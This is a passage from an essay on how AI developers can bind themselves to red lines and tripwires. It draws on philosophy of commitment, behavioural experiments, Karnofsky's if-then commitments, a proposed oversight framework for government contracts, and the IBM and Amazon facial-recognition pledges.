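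In the two-period version of their model, the public's behaviour in the first period depends on the policy it expects in the second. A government that waits until the second period to choose that policy treats the public's earlier behaviour as fixed, and so ignores how expectations of the policy influenced it. Waiting gives the best result only if those expectations had no effect on behaviour, or if the effect made no difference to how well things turned out.

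An AI developer could be in the same position as the government. If a customer expects the developer to relax its usage policy once soldiers depend on its model, the customer has a reason to create that dependence. A rule set in advance would remove that reason, but only if the customer expected the developer to keep it. This argument therefore supports binding later decisions only when outsiders can see the rule and take it seriously.

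Holton takes a stranger version of the problem from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A rich person offers someone a fortune for *intending* to drink a toxin that will make them ill for a day. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the person gets the money before it is time to drink. By then they have no reason to drink the toxin. But anyone who knows this in advance will struggle to form the intention, so they won't get the money.

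A company that promises to stop at some danger level gets part of its reward right away, in goodwill and in recruits who care about safety. When the time comes to stop, it already has that reward, and stopping mostly brings losses. The person in Kavka's toxin puzzle is in a similar position, because he is paid for intending to drink a toxin and has the money before he is due to drink it. But the company has a better reason to follow through, since stopping might still protect people, while drinking the toxin helps nobody.

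### Why trust the earlier self?

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a woman who asks her obstetrician not to give her an anaesthetic during labour, even if she begs for one. She was calm when she made the request, but she wasn't in pain. During labour she knows what the pain is like, which she could only guess at before, so it's hard to be confident that the doctor should obey the earlier request.

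The earlier decision isn't always the calmer one, either. Elster (2015) observes that people tend to make constitutions in more dramatic circumstances than they make ordinary laws. A company might write its red lines during a staff revolt or a scandal, then reconsider them once everyone has had time to think.

Elster also came to doubt that the story of Ulysses tells us much about politics. Spinoza had used it in the seventeenth century to compare ministers who refuse a king's unlawful order with the crew who refused to untie their captain (quoted in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound*, 2000). Elster once took seriously the idea that a society ties itself to the mast when it adopts a constitution. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments*, he credits his change of mind to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who objected that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster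 thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and Ulysses did constrain others as well as himself when he put wax in his crew's ears.

One of Elster's examples is the French constitution of 1791, which barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The assembly was restraining a king who had no part in writing the rule and had recently threatened the assembly with soldiers, so this was not a case of the French state restraining itself. Similarly, 51% of an assembly who expect to lose their majority might require a 67% vote to repeal a law they like.

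The same thing can happen inside a company, where founders bind their successors and a safety team binds the sales staff. Such a rule may still be good, but a new chief executive who never agreed to it has no promise of their own to keep. Whoever defends the rule therefore has to argue that it's right or that the company owes it to somebody to follow it.

*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) offers a more modest reason to consider an earlier judgement, which is that disagreeing with your past self is like disagreeing with another person. If someone sensible disagrees with you, that is some evidence that you are wrong. This seems about the right weight to give a company's earlier decision. It should count for more if the people who made it understood the work and had no contract at stake, and for less if they were guessing or wanted to calm a protest.

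### Recognising the moment

In Holton's account of how people stick to decisions, a *resolution* is an intention that someone forms partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. Weakness of will is unreasonably revising a resolution because of those desires. Revising a resolution is sometimes reasonable, since someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, and then becomes desperately thirsty would be stubborn to carry on.

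In his 2009 lecture notes, *Strength of Will*, Holton separates *reconsidering* a resolution from *revising* it. On his account, someone who reopens the question, decides that revising would be rational and then refuses to revise is being irrational. Someone who never reopens it may be rational, even if they would have changed their mind on reopening it. The smoker can therefore decline to reconsider his resolution when he wants a cigarette, and doesn't have to argue himself out of smoking it.

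Liberman objects that a rule against reconsidering a resolution is open to the same temptation as the resolution itself. If someone badly wants to watch another episode of a television show, they will also want to reconsider their resolution to turn it off. This seems right for individuals, and a company can make the problem worse by holding a meeting to decide whether to reconsider.

People can get round this by giving somebody else the decision. Elster quotes Schelling's description of a clinic in Denver where cocaine addicts could write a letter confessing to their drug use and leave it with the staff. The clinic then tested the addicts at random and posted the letter if a test found cocaine. One doctor addressed his letter to the state medical board and asked it to revoke his licence.

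The clinic had an easy task, because a laboratory can detect cocaine. Elster also describes a Norwegian treatment programme that people could enter freely but couldn't leave for three weeks. Someone with a demanding job might sensibly refuse to enter, because the staff would have heard many excuses and would take a real crisis at work for another one.

Nobody can say when a company is no longer in danger of making too much money from the wrong customer, whereas Ulysses's crew knew they were safe once they had passed the Sirens' island. Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that any departure from them is obvious. This helps, but a simple rule will also cover some cases it wasn't meant to.

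People can also avoid the temptation altogether. Some members of Norway's government opposed even looking for oil north of the 62nd parallel, because they thought politicians would be unable to resist drilling if anyone found it. They lost the argument, and Elster reports that they turned out to be right. A developer with the same worry could refuse to open negotiations over a contract, because refusing will be harder once somebody has named a price.

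### What binding costs

At the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787, one delegate loathed paper money but opposed banning it. He said that nobody could foresee every emergency, and that America couldn't have fought its recent war under such a ban. An AI developer might similarly find that a use it has forbidden has become the best way to protect a hospital from a cyberattack, or that its rule rests on a mistake about what the model can do.

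Constitutions are usually hard to change rather than impossible, and a similar middle course between being bound and being free would weaken this objection. In Norway, one parliament has to propose an amendment and another has to adopt it. Some countries let a larger majority shorten the delay. Kydland and Prescott suggest that new economic rules might take effect only after two years, with some way of acting faster in an emergency. Two years is a very long time in AI, but even a month might be enough for a tempting offer to lose some of its appeal.

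#### A worked example

Suppose a developer has promised not to do a certain kind of work. It has a 30% chance of drifting into the work for bad reasons, which would cause a loss of 100 on an arbitrary scale. It has a 40% chance of discovering good reasons to change the promise, in which case a rule that blocked the change would cause a loss of 50. In the remaining 30% of cases, nobody wants to change anything.

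With no binding, the expected loss is 30% of 100, or 30. With complete binding, the developer never drifts but can't make justified changes either, so the expected loss is 40% of 50, or 20. Now suppose a revision procedure stops 80% of drift but only 20% of justified changes. The expected loss is then 20% of 30, or 6, from the drift it misses, plus 20% of 20, or 4, from the justified changes it blocks, for a total of 10.

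The ranking depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Unbound | Fully bound | Revision procedure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Blocking a justified change costs 100 | 30 | 40 | 14 |
| Drift has only a 4% chance | 4 | 20 | 4.8 |
| Drift costs 1,000 | 300 | 20 | 64 |
| The procedure stops only 40% of drift | 30 | 20 | 22 |

More generally, let *D* be the expected loss from drift with no binding and *J* the expected loss from blocking justified changes with complete binding. A procedure that stops a share *a* of drift and a share *b* of justified changes has an expected loss of (1 − *a*)*D* + *bJ*. If *a* and *b* are equal, the procedure doesn't separate justified changes from drift, and its expected loss falls between *D* and *J*. The developer would then do at least as well, with less paperwork, by choosing either no binding or complete binding, whichever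 has the lower expected loss.

When drift causes a loss of 1,000, complete binding works best because letting through even a fifth of the drift does too much harm. This is a decent argument for absolute rules about catastrophes and more flexible ones about ordinary uses. A developer might reply that stopping could be catastrophic too, if a more reckless competitor took over. If wrongly blocking a change also caused a loss of 1,000, the losses would be 300 with no binding, 400 with complete binding and 140 with the procedure. So people may disagree about absolute rules because they disagree about what would happen if the company stopped.

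All these numbers are invented. A real developer would have to guess at them, and the people guessing might also want the contract. But the example makes it harder to argue for flexibility just by pointing out that rules sometimes block good changes. In the original case, complete binding beats no binding even though justified changes are more likely than drift.

### Experiments with commitment

The worked example assumes that a person bound by an earlier decision will keep to it. Psychologists and economists have tested ways of getting people to stick to their plans, with mixed results.

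The mildest way to bind a later decision is an if-then plan, in which people decide what they will do when a particular situation arises. For instance, someone might decide that if it's Monday morning, they will run before breakfast, rather than just resolving to exercise more. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, that would put the average person with a plan ahead of about 74% of people without one. In a later meta-analysis of 642 tests, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome.

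These studies of if-then plans support naming both a condition and a response, as a tripwire does, at least for people who already want to act. They don't test binding commitments, because nothing stops people from breaking an if-then plan.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested actual binding in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*. They offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 customers (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings among all 710 customers, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group. A follow-up after about two and a half years no longer found a statistically significant effect.

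In another Philippine experiment, *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers an account in which to deposit their own money for six months. If they failed a urine test for nicotine at the end, the money went to charity. Only 11% of the smokers signed up. Smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the effect was still present in a surprise test after a year. That is a respectable result given how few signed up, but about two-thirds of those who did sign up failed and lost their deposits.

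Other commitment devices have worked less well. Anett John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, let bank customers in the Philippines design their own savings plans and choose the penalties for missing payments. The offer increased savings overall, but 55% of those who took it up defaulted, apparently because they had chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour. Bai, Handel, Miguel and Rao (2021) offered commitment contracts to people in rural India with high blood pressure, to encourage them to see a doctor. Many paid for a contract, but the contracts had no detectable effect on visits, and a substantial number of people lost their money.

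*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera et al., 2022) gives a reason to be less enthusiastic about commitment contracts. It found that about half of the people who signed contracts to go to the gym more also signed contracts to go less.

Some of them presumably misunderstood the offer or just said yes to whatever the researchers offered. Willingness to sign a commitment is therefore weak evidence that someone needs it or has thought about it.

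These studies can't show much about companies. The savers and smokers chose their own goals, and the bank that held their money gained nothing if they failed. A company consists of people who want different things, and those who sign a promise may have left by the time it becomes hard to keep. The researchers could also measure success with a bank balance or a urine test, and hardly anyone doubted that saving more or smoking less was good. None of the experiments tested whether a commitment can prevent bad changes of mind while allowing good ones, which the revision procedure in the worked example has to do.

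### Parfit's Russian

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a case in which it's unclear whether a change of mind is good or bad. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

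In middle age the husband becomes cynical and asks his wife to set aside her promise to him. If he were drunk or addicted, she could ignore him because his judgement was clouded. But Parfit supposes that he is of sound mind, and most people think that someone of sound mind can release others from promises made to him. Parfit suggests that she might still refuse, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and the man now asking is only his later self.

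Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the two selves are distinct enough that the older man can't release the wife from her promise, then the younger man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. On Parfit's view, a person can't bind someone else by a promise. Beck adds that the wife has aged too, so she may no longer be the self who promised, and since marriage also rests on a promise, she may not even be his wife.

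This is a good objection to Parfit, but a company can avoid much of it. When a company makes a promise to the public or its staff, its position is more like the wife's than the husband's, because it owes the promise to somebody else. A new chief executive can't release the company from that promise just by having different ideals. The successors also keep the money and reputation that the promise helped to earn, which is a reason for them to inherit the obligation too.

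A private resolution is different, because a company that made no promise to outsiders can release itself. Parfit's later version of the case, which Beck quotes, shows how easy it is to prejudge whether the company should do so. In it, the young man asks his wife to regard the older man he becomes as his "corrupted later self". The older man may be corrupt, or he may have learned something about land from managing it for twenty years.

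### Telling learning from drift

When a developer rewrites a commitment, as Anthropic did with its safety policy in 2026, outsiders can ask four things about the change.

People deciding whether to change a commitment can start by asking whether those who made it foresaw the fact that supposedly justifies the change. On Holton's account, someone makes a resolution to withstand particular pressures, so the arrival of those pressures is a poor reason to reopen it. A company that promised to stay out of a business, knowing that its competitors might enter, can't treat their entry as new information. A foreseen fact can still justify ending the commitment if the people who made it named that fact as a reason to do so.

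It also helps to ask whether the earlier self would have accepted the reason for changing the decision. The young Russian expected his ideals to fade and had already rejected that as a reason to keep the land. But if a new law meant that the state would seize any land he gave to the peasants, he would want to revoke the document himself, because the gift would no longer help them. Rotblat's reason for leaving Los Alamos passes this test easily, since the news about Germany removed his original reason for being there. However, nobody can consult an earlier self, and people easily imagine that it would agree with them. Authors can reduce this problem by writing down at the start what would change their minds.

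A company that profits from revising an earlier decision should produce better evidence for the change than it would need if the change lost it money. Holton says that revising a resolution isn't weakness of will if someone has come to believe that its premise was false, unless that belief is a rationalisation produced by the desires the resolution was meant to defeat. Outsiders can't see a rationalisation directly, but they can see whether the company profits. Profit doesn't prove that the company's reason is bad, because true beliefs are often profitable too.

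Finally, it matters who approves the change. The Russian chose his wife, who was not ideal because she would presumably live more comfortably if he kept the estates. A company would do better to give the decision to people who don't gain from the change, and to consult the people whom the commitment protects. If the executives who want the contract also approve the new rule, the procedure may prevent very little drift.

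Suppose a developer has promised not to sell its model for diagnosing patients because it makes too many mistakes, and three years later it wants to start. If hospital trials have found that the model makes fewer mistakes than doctors, the reason for the promise is gone, and the developer would probably have agreed to this change when it made the promise. If the only change is that a competitor has started selling to hospitals, the model still makes too many mistakes, and the developer is responding to pressure it could have expected. The developer would make money in both cases, so asking who gains doesn't distinguish them. If the developer ran the trials itself, it should let doctors with no stake in the sale check the results before it changes the promise.

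## Writing a criterion that can be checked

Suppose a developer sells a language model to a defence ministry for translating and summarising documents, and worries about where this might lead. It could adopt the rule "no harmful military use", but that would rule out very little. Someone can nearly always argue that a use does more good than harm, for example that a targeting system might spare civilians or that a surveillance tool might catch a bomber. Under this rule, the developer puts off deciding what counts as harmful until it is considering a specific contract, when it is least fit to decide.

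### Rewriting a vague rule

The developer should begin by fixing the baseline:

> The ministry may use the model to translate and summarise documents. We will compare every proposed use with this list, whatever else we have approved since.

The second sentence matters more, because it keeps the baseline from moving with each approval. A baseline can also move if the rule refers to something the customer controls. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* quotes a clause from OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon that bars using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On its own, wording like this would let the department move the limit by changing its policy. A developer can prevent that by tying the clause to the policy in force on the day of signing.

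Next, the developer needs a condition that somebody can observe:

> The tripwire is crossed if the model's output helps anyone name, rank or locate a person or place for attack. Connecting the model to targeting software always counts.

A criterion that can be checked is hard to write. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* calls for prohibitions that are well defined and measurable, but acknowledges that its own example, a ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction, is difficult to define because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows. But one of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) says that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. If the rule mentioned only targeting software, for example, the ministry could keep the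 model away from such software and still use the model's summaries to choose targets. The draft therefore includes both a broad sentence about purpose, which requires judgement, and one concrete sign that is enough to decide the matter without it.

Somebody then has to do the judging:

> Two of our researchers and an outside lawyer will decide whether the condition is met. Nobody who approved the contract or earns anything from defence sales can be one of the three. If the ministry withholds evidence they need, they must treat the condition as met.

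The experiments on escalation are a good reason to exclude whoever approved the contract. Rotblat treated doubt as a reason to carry on, and the last sentence stops the judges from doing the same.

The response needs a deadline, or the company can go on preparing it for ever:

> We will suspend the use within three working days of their decision. If the ministry hasn't agreed within thirty days to give it up, we will end the contract.

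The response also has to be one the company can bear to carry out. Under Anthropic's earlier safety policy, finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop AI companies' safety policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. Still, a very severe response can weaken a tripwire by giving everyone involved a reason not to find that the condition has been met.

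The rule should also have a review date:

> We will review this rule every March, but never while we are negotiating with the ministry. It stays in force until we replace it.

One interviewed researcher worried that red lines would hold back useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. Regular reviews let a company set a line early and correct it later. But if the rule lapses unless it is renewed, the company could abolish it just by forgetting to renew it.

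Finally, the developer needs to deal with near misses and with changes that add up:

> The judges will keep a record of every use that comes close to the condition. Three such uses in a year count as meeting it. So does any series of changes that would have met it if the ministry had asked for them all at once.

People who know exactly where a limit is can stay just short of it, as the bank's lending officers did when they avoided classifying loans as risky. The number three is arbitrary. The judges keep the record because a sales team would have a motive to report no near misses.

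Suppose the ministry asks in May to summarise intercepted phone calls, in July to sort the summaries by speaker, and in September to flag speakers who mention certain places. Each request looks like a modest extension of summarising under "no harmful military use". The new rule requires a decision in May, because phone calls aren't on the original list. The judges might allow that request and record the July one as a near miss. In September they would have to consider all three requests as a whole, which amounts to a system for finding people.

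### If-then commitments

A developer can write criteria about a model's capabilities in much the same way. Karnofsky set out the best-known template in two 2024 papers for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank: *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (September) and *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December). *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) had already called on companies to make "if-then" commitments, and Karnofsky dates the first company policies of this kind to late 2023. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, a possible conflict of interest when he discusses what companies should promise.

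Karnofsky calls the ability that triggers the promised protections a *tripwire capability*. His main example is a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines the novice as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model has the capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

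The company could then release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It would also have to store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get hold of them. If it couldn't do this, it shouldn't deploy or even keep the model.

One advantage of such a criterion is that people can agree to it without agreeing on when the dangerous capability will arrive. Someone who thinks it's decades away expects to pay for little beyond some tests, while someone who thinks it's imminent expects real protections soon.

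Karnofsky wants tripwires to be capabilities that might arrive fairly soon, could plausibly lead to harm, and could do tens of billions of dollars or more in damage. Each should be described exactly enough to guide the design of tests. The protections should also be difficult to put in place, because a company could adopt easy ones as soon as the risk looked at all plausible and wouldn't need to commit to them in advance. His six candidates cover basic and advanced chemical or biological weapons, two kinds of cyberattack, mass persuasion, and the automation of AI research.

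He also thinks that early, voluntary commitments can include an escape clause, which lets a company stop complying if a developer who hasn't made the same promise is close to building more capable models. It's more honest to write this exception down at the start than to discover it later. But an AI company can nearly always point to a less careful competitor, so a loosely worded clause could make the commitment meaningless.

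Karnofsky says that if-then commitments are poorly suited to risks that build up over many small incidents, and that it may be best to handle those by noticing and reacting to them. That's a serious limitation for anyone worried about mission drift, which mostly builds up this way. An if-then commitment works for a model that becomes able to help make a weapon, but a developer whose customer asks for slightly more each month also needs something like the rule about cumulative change.

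### Expensive tests and cheap ones

Karnofsky proposes *limit evals*, the hardest tests that a developer could run in practice. For example, a developer might test whether a model can guide a novice to a biological weapon by having it guide an amateur through a harmless task that is just as difficult, since nobody should run the most direct test, which is to have novices try to make the weapon itself. Limit evals are slow and expensive, and most developers have relied on easier tests, such as written questions about biology.

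Easy tests are better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A model that can't answer questions about biology is very unlikely to be a good adviser in a laboratory, so a bad score is reassuring. A good score proves much less, because answering questions is only part of an adviser's job. Once models do well on all the easy tests, those tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

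In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the expensive kind. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

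*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on written and coding problems in biology from about 5% to over 17%. A developer who relied only on this test would have concluded that AI helps novices a great deal, while one who relied only on the laboratory trial would have concluded that it hardly helps.

The laboratory result is less reassuring than it seems. So few people finished that the data are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. The AI group also had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. The trial ended in August 2025, but the results came out the following February, after developers had released newer models. A company that waits for the best evidence will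 usually have replaced the tested model by the time the results come out.

Karnofsky's answer is to leave a buffer, so that the company acts when cheap tests suggest a capability is near instead of waiting for proof that it has arrived. This seems right for catastrophic risks, but it means the company may act without strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this the "grey zone", and he had not expected it to last so long when he first promoted these policies.

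Criteria about use involve the same choice. The developer in the earlier example could cheaply scan the ministry's requests for words connected with targets, or it could pay people with security clearance to sit with the ministry's staff and watch how they use the answers. The scan would run every day but often be wrong. The developer would learn much more from the visits, but they might happen only twice a year.

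### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that 5% of a developer's reviews involve real drift. A test catches 80% of those cases but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other reviews. Only about 30% of the test's alarms will be correct.

Counting 1,000 reviews shows why. Of these, 50 involve real drift, and the test catches 40 of them. The other 950 are fine, but the test raises an alarm in 95 of them. The developer therefore gets 135 alarms, of which 40, or about 30%, are right. False alarms outnumber real ones because reviews without drift are so much more common.

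Now suppose the developer checks each of the 135 alarms with a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently:

| | Real drift | Nothing wrong | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All reviews | 50 | 950 | |
| First test raises an alarm | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both tests raise an alarm | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |

The developer should match its response to the strength of the evidence. After one alarm, it might freeze any expansion of the project and order a second test within ten days, since neither step does much harm if the alarm is false. After two, it should suspend the work. If it shut a project down after every first alarm, it would be wrong more than twice as often as it was right, and its staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. But it can't ignore first alarms either, because it would miss the 40 real cases among them.

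The right response to a single alarm depends on how much harm continued drift could do. With 95 false alarms for every 40 real ones, an immediate halt is justified if letting drift continue would do more than about 2.4 times as much harm as halting unnecessarily. A questionable translation contract may not meet that standard, but a model that could help someone start a pandemic easily would. In that case, the developer should halt at the first alarm and do the second test afterwards.

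Waiting for two alarms also lets more drift through. The first test alone misses 10 of the 50 real cases, and a developer who acts only when both tests agree misses 18. The second test also helps less if it isn't independent. If the second reviewers read the same summary as the first reviewers, they will tend to repeat the same mistakes. If they repeated half of the false alarms, only about 40% of the cases that set off both alarms would be real drift.

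These percentages are made up, and a real developer wouldn't know how common drift is in its own projects. That rate matters a lot, because if 20% of reviews involved drift, a single alarm from the same test would be correct about two-thirds of the time. A first alarm therefore warrants a stronger response in a project under heavy commercial pressure, where drift is more likely, than in one under little pressure.

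Frequent reviews produce false alarms even when a project hasn't drifted. If reviews are monthly and each has a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 72%. People who have seen several false alarms may start to treat alarms as normal, as engineers did with damage to the shuttle's O-rings. A written record of what caused each one would at least let a reviewer check whether a new alarm resembles the old ones.

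### Uses the developer can't see

A developer needs evidence to check whether a criterion has been met, and some customers won't let it have any. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it has no visibility into them, no technical control and no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). In the same filing, the company said it can't manipulate its model Claude inside classified military networks (Newsday, 2026).

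Anthropic had a reason to stress this: the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, and the company wanted to show that it couldn't interfere with military operations. But a supplier that can't interfere also can't enforce its own limits. A use that its contract forbids might go on every day without the company finding out.

One solution is to keep the model on computers the developer runs. OpenAI takes roughly this approach in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Pentagon's new name). It says that the deployment is limited to the cloud, that OpenAI keeps its own safety systems running, and that OpenAI staff with security clearance stay involved. This is much better than having no access, but those employees can't freely tell their colleagues what they see, and a customer who wants a model on a ship or a drone may need one that works offline.

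A developer could instead supply a model that can translate but has lost most of its other abilities, under a licence that expires. The customer might still restore the missing abilities. Even a model that can only translate could help to choose targets if it translates documents about potential targets.

Contract terms are the easiest option and probably the weakest on their own. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that the Pentagon's AI deals have reportedly been "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main rulebook for federal contracts, so the protections and the procedure for settling disputes are mostly whatever the two sides negotiated. Even an excellent clause is hard to enforce if only the customer's staff know about a breach.

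The Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* proposes that legislators set up independent technical bodies with security clearance to check that safeguards work in classified deployments. This could solve the problem of access without asking soldiers to trust a company's employees. But it requires legislators to act, and a developer with a contract to sign this month can't wait for that.

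A developer can always tell whether it still has access, even when it can't see anything else. It can therefore make losing access a tripwire by promising to withdraw the model if the customer blocks the developer's checks.

### Turner's draft for government contracts

In the spring of 2026, before Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon, Alex Turner wrote a detailed proposal for how the company could limit such work. The published version, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, would suit any large AI supplier. It is unusually complete, and it shows how many decisions it takes to turn a principle into a working rule.

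Turner starts with two standards. The first keeps the company's AI out of any system that selects and attacks targets "unless appropriate human control is exercised over each specific engagement decision". The second forbids using AI on bulk data to build profiles of people unless someone has already identified them as subjects of investigation on the basis of specific facts. The standards allow defence against incoming missiles, logistics, and most intelligence analysis of known suspects.

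Turner makes "appropriate human control" less vague than "harmful" by requiring an identifiable person who is accountable for the decision and forms an independent judgement about it. A system fails if it recommends targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly, even if a human approves every one. Reviewers would consider how many recommendations each person handles and how long they spend on each, but Turner deliberately sets no numerical limits. This makes the standard harder to evade on a technicality, but it also leaves more room to dispute whether a system meets it. Turner might usefully have added a fixed minimum time per decision, with anything shorter automatically treated as a sign of failure.

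The draft closes other loopholes better. An agency can't escape the second standard by buying data from a broker, or by defining "collection" so narrowly that its own activities don't count. The company also can't protect itself by not asking questions, because it counts as having reason to believe something if the facts would have led a reasonable person to ask.

#### Who judges, and how fast

A review body of seven would judge contracts against the standards. At least four members would come from AI research, one from outside AI, such as an expert in the law of war, and two from the teams that sell to or work with government. Those two could not judge their own team's contracts. Giving them seats is a compromise, but they understand the contracts, and the other five could outvote them.

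The review body would have ten business days to reach a finding on a contract that might breach a standard before the company signed it, and could extend this by another ten. If it missed the deadline, the contract could go ahead. Turner wanted to reassure salespeople that reviews wouldn't hold up their deals indefinitely, but under this rule an overworked body would approve contracts by default. The ten days would start only once the body had all the documents, which reduces this risk somewhat.

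The body could not block a contract. The chief scientist or the chief executive could overrule it, but they would have to explain why in writing. A yearly report to all the company's AI staff would say how many times this had happened, without giving details. An employee could also ask about their own project, and if they learned that leaders had overruled a finding against it, the company couldn't require them to keep working on it. This may be the strongest provision in the draft, because it gives the people whose labour the company needs both the information and a way to act on it.

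The body would have a real veto only over removing or weakening the monitoring systems. Turner's draft bars AI from targeting and profiling work on networks that are cut off from the company, and requires the ability to suspend service within 72 hours of a reasonable suspicion. If a customer obstructed the monitoring, the company would have to suspend service within 15 days unless it regained access. Losing access is therefore a tripwire, but after an ordinary suspected breach of a government contract, the chief scientist and chief executive would decide whether to use the 72-hour power.

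#### Protecting the rules from drift

Turner had watched Google change its published principles and wanted to make it hard to weaken the review body quietly. Leaders could change or abolish it only after giving AI staff 30 days' notice, along with a list of any unresolved findings. Cutting its budget or leaving seats empty would count as a change. So would any pattern of actions that, "taken together", damaged its ability to do its job. The draft applies this rule against incremental concessions to the review body, but has no matching clause for a customer whose requests gradually approach a limit. However, the body would re-examine every active contract each year, and any two members could start a review sooner.

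The standards have no expiry date, but they can lapse if Congress passes binding rules at least as strict and both the chief scientist and five of the seven members agree that it has done so. This is a good example of naming in advance what would justify a change.

The weakest point is the chief scientist, who appoints the members, can remove them with a written explanation, and can overrule their findings. Turner knew that the design depended on trusting this person, at least at first. A company that wanted judges with no stake in the outcome would do better to let someone else choose them, perhaps the staff or independent directors.

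#### Would the Pentagon have signed?

One objection is that the Pentagon would have refused these terms. *Governance as a “Blocker”* describes how the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy required contracts to allow "any lawful use". That requirement was nearly incompatible with Turner's draft, which would have made the company ask for the legal memos behind each use and decline any use that failed its standards.

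Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have said no, and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. But Google could then have walked away. Turner also thinks that if Google had shown some independence earlier, it might have been able to form a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Pentagon would have found that coalition harder to replace than Google alone.

The first part of this reply is convincing if the company aims to control what it takes part in. A tripwire that leads it to turn down a contract has then worked, even if the military buys from somebody else. If the company aims to change how the military uses AI, success depends on the coalition, which Turner offers only as a possibility. A developer adopting rules like these should decide beforehand which aim it has, because the customer's first refusal will otherwise look like proof that the rules are unrealistic.

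## What holds a company to its own criteria

Under Turner's draft, reviewers could find that a contract breached Google's standards, and the chief scientist or the chief executive could then overrule them. Any rule a company writes for itself has this problem somewhere. Somebody has to be able to act when the company breaks the rule, preferably somebody it can't overrule or dismiss. It also matters who can change the rule, because a company that can change it at any time can rewrite it instead of breaking it.

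### Public statements

A company that only states its criteria publicly gives nobody else the power to enforce them. Outsiders can complain about a breach, but the company can change the wording whenever it likes.

In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition software. He also opposed using anyone's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, took this to mean IBM had left the business, as most readers probably did.

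Three years later IBM signed a contract with Britain's Home Office to develop a national biometrics database, as Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The £54.7 million contract covered immigration, passports, visas and police investigations, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear*. WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023) quotes an IBM spokesperson calling the work "consistent with our 2020 commitment". A system built for one ministry arguably isn't "general purpose", so IBM may have kept its promise as written. Critics thought IBM had promised to give up searching for one face among many, and nobody had the job of deciding who was right.

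Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software, Rekognition, two days after Krishna's letter. The announcement was two paragraphs long and named a few exceptions, such as groups that look for missing children. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's terms of service, which few people read. On 24 June the terms didn't mention the moratorium. By 26 June they did, but limited it to criminal investigations. Amazon had narrowed its promise in about two weeks.

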